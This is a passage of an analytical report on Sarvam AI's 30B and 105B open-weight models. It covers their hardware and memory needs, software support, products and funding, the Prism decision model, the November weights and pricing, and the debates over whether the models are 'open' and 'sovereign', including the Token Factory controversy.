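The size of the lead also depends on how well each model's software was tuned. Sarvam rewrote the 30B's kernels for each type of hardware and doesn't report doing the same for Qwen. The total difference still matters to a customer who would use either model without tuning it further, but it reflects the software tuning as well as the models.

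Sarvam reports that the lead grows to as much as tenfold for Indian languages once the tokenizer is included. The two effects multiply, so a server that produces three times as many tokens and needs a third as many per word produces nine times as many words. Shravan's measurements support a figure of this size. Qwen3 needs 3.4 times as many tokens as the 30B in Hindi, so even the lowest H100 lead would become tenfold. In English the two tokenizers are almost equal, so the lead stays about the same.

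Against gpt-oss or Gemma 3, the tokenizer would add little or nothing to a lead in Hindi.

Sarvam optimized the 105B model only for servers. It wrote custom kernels for latent attention and divided the large token tables among the GPUs, so no single GPU has to score all 262,000 possible next tokens.

### How much memory the models need

The model may use any of its experts for the next token, so the minimum memory is its total parameter count multiplied by the bytes per parameter.

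| Bits per weight | 30B | Enough to run it | 105B | Enough to run it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 GB | One 80 GB H100 | 212 GB | Four H100s |
| 8 | 32 GB | One 48 GB L40S | 106 GB | Two H100s |
| 4 | 16 GB | A laptop with 32 GB | 53 GB | One H100 |

The figures in the table cover only the weights. The KV cache and the serving program need several more gigabytes, and a busy service needs much more for its users' caches. Files with 4-bit weights are also larger than listed, because they store a scale for each small group of weights and keep some parts of the model at higher precision. The 4-bit version of the November 105B is 65 gigabytes and runs on a single 96-gigabyte workstation card, according to 葉's *印度 Sarvam AI 發表升級版開源模型 單張顯卡即可運行* (2026).

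Three H100s have enough memory for the 105B at 16 bits, but serving programs normally divide the model's 64 attention heads equally among the GPUs, and 64 isn't divisible by three. Sarvam AI uses four GPUs in its SGLang example. ApX, which runs an online memory calculator, lists eight H100s as the minimum, though it estimates that the model needs about 204 gigabytes of memory. Sarvam AI also requests eight GPUs in one of its examples for the 30B, which fits on one. The figure may recur because a standard server has eight GPUs.

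The original download of the 105B is larger still. Its weights were published at 32 bits, and at that precision the files would come to about 424 gigabytes. A volunteer, abhinand, converted them to 16 bits in *sarvam 105b bf16*, keeping only the routers at full precision to avoid changing which experts are chosen.

A bank or a government department could afford hardware on this scale, but it won't necessarily save money. At the IndiaAI Mission's price of ₹139 per GPU per hour, two H100s for the 8-bit 105B cost about ₹200,000 ($2,300) a month. Sarvam's API charges an introductory ₹10 per million input tokens and ₹25 per million output tokens, so a voice request of the assumed length costs about ₹0.04. The company would need about 5 million requests a month to break even, or about two per second around the clock. The true number is higher because the API gives a large discount on input it has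 recently processed. The stronger reason for the company to run the model itself is to keep customers' data on its own machines.

### On a laptop

Sarvam AI provides 4-bit files of the 30B model for llama.cpp and for two programs with simpler interfaces, Ollama and LM Studio. In this format, weights usually average a little under 5 bits, which makes the model about 19 gigabytes. It fits in the memory of a 32-gigabyte laptop with room for other programs, but not in that of a 16-gigabyte one.

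The mixture-of-experts design helps more on a laptop than on a busy server, because a laptop serves only one user. For each token, the laptop has to read only the active weights and the output table, about 2 gigabytes at this precision. The slowest M3 MacBook Pro reads 100 gigabytes a second, so it could write at most about 50 tokens a second. With a dense model of the same size, it would have to read all 19 gigabytes for each token and could write only about five a second.

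Long prompts are a bigger problem, because prefill speed depends on arithmetic throughput and a laptop has far less of it than an H100. Sarvam's example commands limit the context to 4,096 tokens. Users can raise that limit, and a full 64K window would add only 1.3 gigabytes of cache. However, they may wait a long time for the first word of an answer about a long document.

Running the 30B on one's own hardware became more important in July, when Sarvam AI withdrew the model from its API. The hosted replacement for voice agents, the conversational 105B, activates about four times as many parameters per token as the 30B.

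### Software support, in March and now

Running a model requires a program that uses its weights to compute output. The main programs here are Hugging Face's Transformers library, which is the usual choice for experiments, and vLLM and SGLang, which serve many users efficiently. Each needs code for every new architecture.

At release, none of the three offered a simple installation. Transformers had no built-in code for the models, so users had to turn on the "trust remote code" option, which lets the library run Python files that come with the weights. Organisations with strict security rules often forbid this or review the files first. SGLang users had to install the latest development version from source.

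Support for the models in vLLM was still awaiting approval. In the meantime, Sarvam AI offered a "hard" option, building a modified vLLM from source, and an "easy" one, running a script that installed version 0.15.0 and patched in the missing code. Users of the 8-bit 105B also had to switch off one feature to stop the server from hanging and crashing at startup.

Laptop users had trouble too. In *GGUF Please*, an early discussion on the 30B's page, anubhav200 asked Sarvam for files in llama.cpp's GGUF format after trying to make them and finding that the architecture was new. Sarvam met that request with its official 4-bit files.

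vLLM added support for the Sarvam architecture in version 0.18.0, released later in March. The release notes credit the code to a contributor named rahul-sarvam. Vultr now gives a single command that starts the 105B on eight Blackwell GPUs with the standard 0.18.0 package, and a similar one for the 30B. vLLM's *[Transformers v5] SarvamMLAForCausalLM* (2026), a bug report from 1 April, describes how a change in version 5 of Transformers stopped the 105B from loading in a test. The developers have since closed the report.

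Transformers probably still lacks built-in support for the models, since Vultr's commands include the "trust remote code" option even with the newer vLLM. NVIDIA's examples for Megatron Bridge, a tool that converts the models for further training, also include it.

Sarvam's own instructions are out of date. Its page for the 8-bit 105B still describes vLLM support as pending, so a newcomer who follows it may patch an old version unnecessarily. Sarvam AI's *sarvam 30b fp8* also gives settings for the 8-bit 30B that divide the experts between two GPUs, as NVIDIA and Sarvam did at the start of their joint work, and leave mixed batching off. A company that wants the speeds from that work will have to set up separate GPUs for reading prompts and writing output itself.

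## What was built on the models by December 2026

Within a week of the release, other developers were making smaller copies of the models. On 12 March QuantTrio posted a compressed version of the 30B that takes up 26 gibibytes, less than half the size of the original. Another developer posted a 4-bit copy on Hugging Face for the A100, the NVIDIA chip that preceded the H100. These copies are cheaper to run than the original but have no new abilities.

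The two models together have fewer than a thousand downloads on AIKosh, which is very few for models with government backing. But download counts are a poor measure of use, because a bank could download the 105B once and run it on millions of calls, and most customers use the models through Sarvam's API and products without downloading them.

### Products and customers

In July Sarvam AI opened two more products to customers. Voice Agents lets companies build telephone agents and monitor their calls, using software that Sarvam had previously run only internally. Cowork is a workspace where an agent does office tasks, on request or on a schedule, using tools such as Gmail and Slack. By November, Voice Agents customers could also split calls between up to five versions of an agent, for example to try a new greeting on 10% of callers first.

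Free Press Journal's *Sarvam AI slashes Vision API pricing* reports that customers had digitised more than 35 million pages since February using Sarvam Vision, which reads scanned documents and is a different model from Sarvam 30B and 105B.

The Iris Lab's *The Indic model file* (2026) describes several months of running a Sarvam language model on real customer-support conversations. The lab found the model warmer in Hinglish than any frontier model it tried, at about a thirtieth of the price. But the model's stated confidence was worthless. It once gave a confidence of 0.9 to a fluent reply that had nothing to do with the question. Hindi verbs often show the speaker's gender, and when the model referred to itself it used a default gender that nobody had chosen. Two of the three worst bugs were in the lab's own prompt.

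The most prominent public customer is the Indian military. In October, Sarvam signed a memorandum of understanding with the headquarters of the Integrated Defence Staff, which coordinates the army, navy and air force. According to a news item on the jobs site Simplify, Sarvam will develop AI applications for military operations, training and decision-making, and provide technical support once they are in use. Such a memorandum usually sets out a plan, so it is weak evidence that any of the three services already uses the 105B.

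### The June funding round

In June, Sarvam raised $234 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion, according to CNA's *Indian AI model developer Sarvam raises US$234 million* (2026). The IT services company HCLTech invested $150 million, almost two-thirds of it. If the valuation includes the new money, HCLTech bought about 10% of Sarvam, compared with the 1% to 2% the government was expected to hold.

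The round raised less than the $300 million Sarvam had reportedly sought, but more than eight times the cost of the computing under the government's deal. Sarvam needed private money for its next models because its access to subsidised GPUs had ended in March, according to *Sarvam Unveils Upgraded 105B AI Model* (Faisal, 2026).

HCLTech also agreed to develop language models and other AI products with Sarvam for HCLTech's clients worldwide. That could help Sarvam as much as the cash, since a young company has trouble selling to large foreign firms by itself. In November, Sarvam appointed Sashikumar Sreedharan, who had run Google Cloud in India, as its president and chief business officer. Business Today's *Sarvam's next big bet* (2026) presented the appointment as a change of priorities, now that the harder task was to turn Sarvam's research into a lasting international business.

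### What became of the 30B

In June, Sarvam AI removed Sarvam-M from its API and recommended the 30B and the 105B as replacements. In July it removed the 30B as well, so developers who had switched to it had to move again within about two months.

Sarvam's own telephone service, Samvaad, ran on the 30B when Sarvam released the weights, but 葉 reports that the company has since switched it to the November version of the 105B. The November update did not include new weights for the 30B.

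### The plan for a trillion parameters

In March, Sarvam AI wrote that it was ready to build much larger models, including ones specialised for coding and agentic work. In late July, at Epoch 2026, the company's first developer conference, Pratyush Kumar said that Sarvam was training a model with more than a trillion parameters from scratch in India and expected to have it within six months. Kanchwala, in *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model*, lists the model's intended strengths as coding, cybersecurity, simulation and scientific research. Sarvam also took on Devendra Singh Chaplot, formerly of Mistral, as an adviser on the project.

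The model is not late, since six months from the conference is the end of January 2027. At the start of December, Sarvam AI still described the 105B as its flagship and offered no larger model of its own through the API.

The computation for the final training run looks affordable, at least if most of the parameters are in experts. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token. Training a model with that layout on 15 trillion tokens would take:

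6 × 32 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 2.9 × 10^24 operations

That is about four times the estimate for the 105B. 4,096 H100s would finish in a little over three weeks at 35% of peak speed, or about 11 weeks at 11%. At ₹139 per GPU-hour, this would cost between $3.5 million and $11 million, a small part of what Sarvam raised in June.

The schedule looks harder to meet than the budget. Sarvam launched the 105B ten months after the government selected the company, and much of the work was in preparing data and keeping large clusters running. Keeping clusters running is harder with a model ten times the size. The new model is also meant to be good at coding, one of the original 105B's weak points.

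### Prism, a model for making decisions

On 4 November, Sarvam launched Prism, a model built on the 105B that chooses between fixed options instead of writing text. A company might use it to send a customer's complaint to the billing or technical team, to sort a document by type, or to judge whether an AI agent has done its job. Sarvam published the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, so a company can train Prism further on its own past decisions.

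Free Press Journal's *Sarvam AI Unveils Prism Decision-Making Model With 44ms Response Time* reports that Prism answers in 44 milliseconds on an NVIDIA B200, a Blackwell server GPU. Sarvam AI says Prism returns a probability for every option. It can probably do this in a single pass, by reading the request and the options together and comparing the options' scores. Sarvam's price list fits this explanation, since the company charges for input but not output on Clef, a similar decision model on the same service.

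A rough calculation also fits. A B200 GPU can read about 8 trillion bytes a second from memory. Even a fairly short request uses most of the experts, so the GPU has to read nearly all the weights once, which takes about 13 milliseconds at 8 bits per weight. That leaves about 30 milliseconds for arithmetic and other delays. If the model wrote out its reasoning, each token would add at least 1.4 milliseconds, so 100 tokens would add at least 140.

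Prism's score of 71.8, an average over three benchmarks, was the highest of the 25 decision models Sarvam tested that responded in under 100 milliseconds. The time limit excludes slower models that might make better decisions. Prism could get more or less than 71.8% of a company's decisions right, depending on the task, since routing complaints between two teams is much easier than choosing between 50 product codes.

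On Sarvam's own Indian-language benchmark, Prism scored 82.5, ahead of Perplexity Decider v1.2 with 75 and Jev 1.14 with 70.8.

### When to trust an automatic decision

For many companies, the probabilities will be more useful than the average score. A company can accept Prism's answer when the model's confidence is high and pass other cases to staff. This works only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right.

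Among answers that Prism gave with at least 90% confidence, 2.2% were wrong in English and 4.4% in Indian languages. Both error rates are lower than Prism's probabilities implied, and Sarvam found the same at every threshold it tried from 50% to 95%. Prism is therefore somewhat underconfident, which is safer in an automated system than overconfidence. Its probabilities are clearly better than the made-up confidence figures that the Iris Lab got from a Sarvam chat model, although the error rate in Indian languages is still twice that in English.

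How much work this saves depends on how many cases reach the threshold. Suppose a support desk gets 10,000 requests in Hindi and Prism's confidence is at least 90% for 6,000 of them. Prism would misroute about 264 of those, and staff would handle the other 4,000 requests. If only 1,000 requests reached the threshold, the error rate could be just as low, but staff would still have to handle 9,000.

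Models that choose from a list often favour an option because of its position. In another of Sarvam's results, Prism gave the same answers to all 2,000 test questions when the order of the options changed, but only after software had put the options into a fixed order. The model therefore received the same input each time, so its answers could hardly differ. This step is useful to customers, but any decision model could use it.

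### Sarvam-105B-1711

On 22 November, Sarvam released new weights for the 105B. The number in the release's name is probably a date, 17 November. Kumar called it "one of the best Flash-Lite class models, open or closed". Flash-Lite is Google's cheapest line of Gemini models. Sarvam was now comparing the 105B with the inexpensive models that companies use for large numbers of routine conversations, whereas at the summit it had compared it with reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1.

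The update is meant to follow instructions better, use tools more reliably and handle Indian languages better. Developers normally improve these abilities in post-training. The total and active parameter counts are unchanged, so Sarvam most likely trained the existing model further instead of repeating the pre-training.

The context window has reportedly grown to 160K (163,840) tokens, though the API still allows only 128K. Sarvam had already extended the original model's position encoding to exactly 163,840 tokens, so the weights may have needed little or no change.

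Sarvam published the weights in two formats. The smaller is 65 gigabytes and uses NVIDIA's NVFP4, which stores each weight in 4 bits and adds an 8-bit scale for every 16 weights. That averages 4.5 bits per weight, or about 60 gigabytes for the whole model, so the other 5 gigabytes are presumably parts Sarvam kept at higher precision.

On a 96-gigabyte RTX Pro 6000, this leaves 31 gigabytes for the KV cache and the serving program. A conversation that fills the 160K window needs about 6 gigabytes of cache, so the card can hold at most five such conversations at once. A small office could run the model on a single workstation.

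According to Kanchwala, Sarvam released recipes for training and running the model along with the weights. A recipe is usually a set of scripts and settings. It can save a bank's engineers weeks of trial and error when they adapt the model to the bank's documents, but the engineers would have to supply the training examples.

### The new scores

Sarvam tested the new weights on eight benchmarks for conversational agents. The table shows the averages.

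| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 74.0 |
| **Sarvam-105B-1711** | **73.9** |
| GPT-6 Luna | 66.3 |
| Original Sarvam 105B | 42.6 |

The new version is level with Google's model and well ahead of OpenAI's. It scores 31 points higher than the original, a very large gain for a model of the same size. But Sarvam chose the eight tests to suit its own market, so the tie with Gemini applies to customer-service agents and similar work. It is weak evidence of how the two models compare on mathematics or long coding tasks.

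The score for Indian languages rose even more, from 30.1 to 79.1. If this was one of the eight tests, the other seven rose from an average of about 44 to 73, so the improvement was broad and Indian languages account for only about a fifth of it.

### Why the original scored only 30.1

In March, Sarvam had reported that the 105B won 90% of comparisons in Indian languages. That win rate and the score of 30.1 for the same weights measure different things, so they don't contradict each other.

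If the 105B handled 30% of difficult Hindi requests correctly and its unnamed opponent handled 10%, the 105B could win most comparisons and still fail most requests. When both answers were wrong, it could win because its answer was better written.

The tasks were probably harder as well. Each March prompt asked for one answer, while a test for conversational agents usually involves several steps, such as understanding a complaint, finding the customer's order and applying the company's refund rules, and one mistake can spoil the result. If a model gets each step of a six-step task right 82% of the time, it completes the whole task 30% of the time (0.82^6). At 96% per step, it completes the task 78% of the time. A fairly modest gain in reliability per step could therefore produce a jump like the one Sarvam reported.

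The choice of test may have widened the gap. By November, Sarvam had months of experience with voice agents and could train the new weights for the skills its benchmarks measure, whereas the original model had no such preparation. Companies that run similar agents should see much of the benefit, but someone who wants an essay in Marathi may notice a smaller change.

The low score is also believable because the original 105B did badly on Dawar and colleagues' database questions, where fluent writing earned no credit.

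Sarvam AI's documentation says the model now runs on the new weights, but the same page still advertises the 90% win rate and the March scores in mathematics and web search. Those figures are best read as results for the original model.

### What the 105B costs

Because most requests contain more input than output, companies often quote a single "blended" price that assumes three input tokens for every output token. At Sarvam's ₹10 per million for input and ₹25 for output, that comes to:

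(3 × ₹10 + 1 × ₹25) / 4 = ₹13.75

The 105B's blended price is about $0.15. Kanchwala's report on the November release mistakenly gives that figure as the equivalent of the ₹25 output price, which is about $0.27. The same report lists Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at $0.85, presumably also a blended price, which makes it 5.7 times as expensive as the 105B. Comparing Google's blended price with Sarvam's output price would give a ratio of only about three.

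The actual cost depends on the task. For the voice request that NVIDIA and Sarvam used in their tests, which is almost all input, the average is about ₹10.50 per million tokens. Caching can reduce this much further, because Sarvam charges ₹0.25 per million tokens for input it has recently processed. If 3,000 of the request's 3,584 input tokens were standing instructions already in the cache, the request would cost about ₹0.01 instead of ₹0.04. Reasoning raises the cost because it adds output tokens.

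Sarvam's API also sells other companies' models, which allows a comparison on one price list. The prices are in rupees per million tokens.

| Model | Input | Output | Blended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 105B | 10 | 25 | 13.75 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 14 | 55 | 24.25 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18 | 230 | 71.00 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 200 | 950 | 387.50 |

Kimi costs 28 times as much as the 105B, but it is one of the best open-weight models. DeepSeek's model is the closer competitor. It costs less than twice as much as the 105B, accepts images and has a context window of about a million tokens.

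In November, Sarvam cut the 105B's blended price by two-thirds, from $0.44 to $0.15. Faisal reports that the company had doubled the number of tokens it could generate per second on one GPU. That would account for a cut of about half, so the rest must have come from other savings or a lower margin. Sarvam calls the prices introductory and guarantees them only until the end of 2026.

Reports differ on the price before the November cut. In July, Kanchwala gave it as $0.80 per million blended tokens, almost twice the blended price of $0.44 that 葉 gives. Sarvam may have lowered the price between July and the November cut. The $0.80 could also have been the output price, since an input price of $0.32 would then give a blended price of $0.44. Sarvam compared the $0.80 with $4.50 for GPT-5.4 Mini and $9 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which look more like output prices than blended ones.

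### The models due in early December

When Kumar announced the new weights on 22 November, he also promised several more models for vision, speech and edge devices such as phones within two weeks, which means by 6 December. As of 3 December, Sarvam AI's change log listed none of them. Its newest entry was timestamps for each word in Saaras v4, the speech recognition model from July.

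## The dispute over "open" and "sovereign"

Sarvam AI calls the 30B and the 105B open source and presents them as infrastructure for "sovereign AI development". The licence largely settles whether the models are open source, but whether they support sovereign AI development depends on which of several meanings of "sovereign" is used.

### What the licence allows

Apache 2.0, a standard software licence in use since 2004, allows a bank to run Sarvam 105B for millions of customers, retrain it on its own documents, sell the result and keep the new weights secret, without paying or telling Sarvam. Some open-weight licences are more restrictive. Meta's Llama 3 licence, for example, requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission.

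The conditions are light. Anyone who passes the model on has to include the licence, keep Sarvam's copyright notices and mark the files they changed. They get no right to use Sarvam's name as a brand, and Sarvam gives no warranty.

The licence also has a patent clause. If Sarvam held a patent on part of the 105B's design, releasing the model under Apache 2.0 would give every user a free licence to that patent for using the model. A user who sued someone, claiming that the model infringed the user's own patent, would lose that licence. The clause covers only the patents of Sarvam and other contributors, so it does not protect users against a claim from DeepSeek or any other company whose ideas went into the design.

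Sarvam can't take these permissions back from people who follow the terms. It could put a stricter licence on its next model, but the March weights stay available on the same terms as long as someone has a copy.

### Open source or open weights?

The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the usual definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. It requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system, and that the developer supply the parameters, the code and detailed information about the training data. The table shows how Sarvam 105B and Apertus, a Swiss model, compare with these requirements.

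| What the developer must supply | Sarvam 105B | Apertus 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters on open terms | Yes | Yes |
| Code for running the model | Yes | Yes |
| Code for training it and preparing the data | No | Yes |
| Enough detail about the data to build an equivalent model | No | Yes |

The definition requires a full description of where the training data came from and how the developer selected and filtered it, with a list of the public datasets. It doesn't require the data itself, because some of it may be private or under copyright. Sarvam has published only an outline of its data, so the 105B fails a definition that some free-software advocates already consider too lenient. The training recipes released with the November weights help people adapt the model, but they don't supply the missing description. The 30B fails for the same reason, so "open weights" is the right label for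 both. Sarvam AI's AIKosh listing for the 105B is tagged "Open", which is accurate only in the sense that anyone can download the model.

The missing parts, including the training data, hardly matter to a bank that wants a Hindi assistant. A researcher would need the training text to search it for exam questions that later appeared in a benchmark, or to measure how much of it was in Santali. The missing parts matter most to an Indian university that wants to build the next model, because it would have to collect and clean trillions of tokens again.

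Apertus includes those missing parts. Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released it in September 2025 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, also under Apache 2.0. Besides the weights, they published the training code, copies of the model saved at intervals during training, and scripts for rebuilding the training text, which covers more than 1,000 languages. They excluded text from websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, even if an older crawl had already copied the pages.

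By the formula used earlier for Sarvam's models, the 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations to train, more than eight times as many as the 105B. Its openness didn't make it a strong model, and it trailed Alibaba's Qwen3 in mathematics and coding. But its makers were public institutions with no product to protect. Sarvam sells access to its models, and its cleaned Indian-language text is one of the few assets that a rival can't get by downloading the weights.

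### Five meanings of "sovereign"

Developers use "sovereign" loosely. On AIKosh, the Indian government's repository, Chandorkar Technologies describes a small writing model as "sovereign" and says it uses the architecture of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. In the arguments about Sarvam, the word has at least five meanings.

| Meaning | Does the 105B qualify? |
|---|---|
| Trained in India | Yes |
| Owned by Indians | Partly |
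| Able to run on Indian soil | Yes |
| Free of foreign parts | No |
| Possible to rebuild if foreign suppliers cut access | Probably, but only by Sarvam and only while India's GPUs last |

Sarvam trained both models entirely in India, on Yotta's machines. Anyone with enough GPUs can run them in India without connecting to a foreign company.

Sarvam is an Indian company with both Indian and foreign shareholders. HCLTech appears to own about a tenth of it, and Free Press Journal reported that the Indian government was expected to hold 1% to 2%. Its backers also include the American venture capital firms Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures. Foreign shareholders can influence what Sarvam builds next but can't withdraw the weights it has already released.

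The 105B is not sovereign if that means having no foreign parts. Sarvam AI relied on NVIDIA at nearly every stage, including for training chips, software and some of the training text. It connected the chips with InfiniBand, NVIDIA's networking hardware, and compressed the weights to 8 bits with NVIDIA's ModelOpt software. Sarvam AI acknowledges that NVIDIA contributed libraries for pre-training, alignment and serving.

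Many of the design and training ideas came from Chinese companies, chiefly DeepSeek. Sarvam AI's example server commands for the 105B use a tool-request parser written for GLM-4.5, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, so the 105B probably writes its tool requests in the same format.

Sarvam's dependence on DeepSeek's methods and its dependence on NVIDIA's chips carry different risks. DeepSeek can't take back a published paper, and Sarvam's engineers now know how to use the methods in it. NVIDIA or the American government could stop the supply of chips. Making a model fully open doesn't remove that risk, since Apertus, a fully open Swiss model, was also trained on NVIDIA chips.

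### What happens if access is cut

The risk of losing access became a public issue in June 2026. Business Today's *'Don't confuse access with ownership'* (2026) reports that Pratyush Kumar called a ban affecting Anthropic's Fable model a good reason for more people to recognise the need for sovereignty. The magazine connected the ban with export controls. Later that month S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at India's IT ministry, sought assurances in Washington against "abrupt AI technology cutoffs". ANI's *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026) reports that India wanted to use models such as Anthropic's Claude in its digital infrastructure, and that the American side offered trusted partners consistent access.

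A cutoff would affect Indian models much more slowly than it would affect Indian users of Claude. A foreign company can close an API in a day, but the 105B would keep running on GPUs already in India. The country could probably also rebuild it. *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Sahdev, 2026) counts more than 38,000 GPUs available through the IndiaAI Mission. The final training run for the 105B took roughly one to three weeks on 4,096 H100s. Not all of the 38,000 are H100s, but the mission wouldn't need new chips to repeat a run of that size.

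This has two limits. First, Sahdev writes that a GPU is outdated within a few years and close to scrap after about eight. A long cutoff would therefore leave India able to repeat its 2026 models while other countries moved on to much larger ones. Second, only Sarvam has the data and the training code. If a foreign company bought Sarvam, or if its engineers left, India would still have the weights but would lose much of its ability to make a successor. Publishing the data and code, as the Swiss did, would reduce that risk.

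### Can a model that anyone can download be sovereign?

Calling the 105B a national asset can seem contradictory, because a company in Shenzhen or a foreign army can download it as easily as an Indian ministry can. Under the licence, neither Sarvam nor the Indian government can exclude anyone, charge a fee or attach political conditions. If sovereignty means control over who uses a technology, as it does with weapons, India gave up that control on 6 March.

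The reply is that sovereignty over a model means being able to build and run it without anyone's permission, and other people's copies don't take that ability away from India. Free copying makes the ability to run the model more secure, because no single company can end it. When Sarvam withdrew the 30B from its API in July, developers who depended on the API had to switch models, while anyone who had downloaded the weights could keep running it. Exclusivity still matters for some uses, and Apache 2.0 allows modified versions to be kept private. For example, the Integrated Defence Staff, which signed a memorandum with Sarvam in October, could have a version trained on classified documents and never publish it.

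I find no good answer within this reply to one further point, though.

DeepSeek's open weights let India run a model without permission just as Sarvam's do, and they come from a stronger developer. Sarvam 105B adds the ability to build a model, because Indian engineers chose its training text and safety rules and can change both in the next version. In November, Sarvam's own business made that difference central to the argument.

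### Token Factory

On 16 November 2026, Sarvam opened Token Factory, a service that runs language models on GPUs in India and charges by the token. Developers reach every model through one API that follows OpenAI's format, so a company can often move an existing application to the service by changing the API address, key and model name.

*Sarvam AI Offers Chinese Models* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that the service opened with eight models, six of them Chinese. Business Standard's *Explained* (2026) names seven: Sarvam's 105B, two DeepSeek models, two GLM models from Z.ai, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Google's Gemma 4. Bordoloi also lists an eighth, Alibaba's Qwen.

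On 17 November, a day after the launch, Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026) reported that Vivek Raghavan, Sarvam's other founder, had warned against depending on foreign models. Many people online asked why a company the state had chosen to build Indian models was now selling Chinese ones.

DeepSeek was already a large part of the business. Business Standard's *Sarvam faces backlash for offering Chinese AI models on its platform* (2026), a Bloomberg report, gives Sarvam's figure of more than 450 billion tokens a day on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash alone. At the prices in Sarvam AI's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017*, and assuming three input tokens for every output token, that usage would bring in about ₹1.1 crore ($120,000) a day before GPU costs. Actual revenue could be far lower, because Sarvam charges only ₹0.25 per million tokens for input it has recently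 processed.

Some of the criticism was about misuse of public money. Bordoloi, who mostly defended Sarvam, wrote that public money was in a way subsidising GPUs that mainly hosted Chinese models. Kumar denied this, writing that Sarvam had used subsidised GPUs to train the 105B but served other companies' models on GPUs "we have privately procured, without any government support", according to webindia123's *Sarvam did not misuse IndiaAI Mission support over Chinese model row* (2026). He added that about 20 startups had received subsidised access.

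The evidence favours Kumar. Sarvam's subsidised access ended in March, eight months before the launch, and in June the company raised far more private money than the government's computing deal was worth. On 25 November Krishnan said the ministry saw no misuse, though he based this partly on "what Sarvam has told us", which is weaker evidence than an audit.

Kumar also said that the subsidy went to the cloud companies that supplied the GPUs and not to Sarvam, according to Rediff's *Sarvam AI Co-Founder Counters Social Media Scrutiny On Token Factory* (2026). This point is less convincing, because Sarvam benefits from discounted GPUs whether the government pays Sarvam or the suppliers.

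The other criticism was that Sarvam should spend its effort on building models. Kumar told Bloomberg that the company's mission hadn't changed and that selling tokens would help pay for building models. Bordoloi agreed, arguing that a startup that puts ideological purity ahead of survival helps no one. Krishnan also said that AI companies need revenue, and that government departments use open-weight models to keep data in the country. AIKosh offers models from Google and Microsoft for download. None of this guarantees that the revenue will go into new Indian models. Sarvam has promised a trillion-parameter model by the end of January, which would be better evidence that it does.

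### Does hosting in India protect the data?

Raghavan's main defence of Token Factory was that users' data stays in India. Otherwise, he told Bloomberg, Indians would pay for the tokens and foreign companies would also collect their data.

This is a good argument against using DeepSeek's own service in China. Weights are only numbers, and a conversation can't reach Beijing unless the software running them opens a connection. Running Chinese weights on an Indian server therefore removes the most direct route for a leak. It doesn't remove the kind of political bias that Sarvam had to filter out of its training data for Sarvam-M, and an agent with access to email or the web could still send data out by mistake.

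Locating a server in India doesn't make it secure either. *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?* (Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, 2026) describes underground markets that sell prompts and answers taken from companies that host models, reportedly for about $1,000 a terabyte. These records can expose access tokens for the code-hosting site GitHub, browser cookies and the network addresses of banks' core systems. The paper argues that India has no mature security standard for such hosts, so Token Factory's customers have to rely largely on Sarvam's own assurances.

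### The case for public money

The government says it aims to strengthen the domestic AI industry and make India more self-reliant in technology. ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reports that by August the government had selected 20 proposals for foundation models, 12 for large multimodal models and eight for small language models. Krishnan has also described the programme as an answer to doubters. At the launch of an Indian video model in June, he said it proved such work could succeed in India, according to The Pioneer's *India won't be second to anybody in developing AI models* (2026).

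Kumar's distinction between access and ownership is the strongest argument for the spending. A country that only rents foreign models can lose access to them through a decision it has no part in, and it can't train a team of model builders within weeks. The full computing bill was modest, at about $28 million, but it would have used up more than half of the $41 million Sarvam had raised in its 2023 funding round. Private investors put in $234 million only after the models were released, which suggests that public money paid for the riskiest stage.

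That argument is stronger for subsidising a first model than for a permanent subsidy. Krishnan said in November that the government was still supporting Sarvam's work on the trillion-parameter model, although the company's earlier access to subsidised GPUs had ended. He didn't say what form the new support took. Sarvam, now worth $1.5 billion, should find it easier to pay for its own computing than it did in 2025.

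### The case against

Sahdev thinks the government should subsidize data instead of computing, since India's advantage is its many languages. In his view, a subsidy should pay only for things that wouldn't happen without it, and competition among chip makers and cloud companies already lowers the price of computing every year.

The record of Sarvam's models partly supports him. More GPUs would not produce more natural text in a language such as Santali, which has very little text online. A public collection of speech and writing would also help every developer, unlike a GPU grant, which helps one company at a time. But cheap computing is no use to a country that can't buy it, and developers need GPUs to turn a small amount of text into a larger synthetic collection.

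Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan accept that foundation models deserve support but object to how large a share these models receive. They cite the news site ThePrint, which counted 304 approvals for subsidised computing up to 8 October. Builders of foundation models received ₹10.58 billion of the ₹12.75 billion committed, or 83%. Government bodies received 12.5%, and researchers, students and fellows received 0.8%, with some researchers receiving ₹18. Everyone else received less than 4%.

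These shares show how much the programme depends on a committee choosing the right few companies. They don't prove waste, because training a large model costs thousands of times as much as a typical student project. The two writers would prefer a policy that lets many firms try and fail, including firms that make chips, security products and tools for running models.

The government could partly answer both objections by requiring the companies it funds to publish their training text and code. Researchers could then build on work the public helped pay for, and the country would depend less on any one company's survival. Sarvam promised open weights after public pressure in 2025 but made no similar promise about its data.

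The state may also support Indian models by buying them. Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) reported on 9 November that the government might ask critical sectors such as defence and aerospace to give priority to Indian models and avoid foreign frontier systems. That would give Sarvam steady revenue and protect those sectors from suddenly losing access to foreign models. But those sectors would have to use weaker models for some difficult work, especially coding, until Indian developers catch up.
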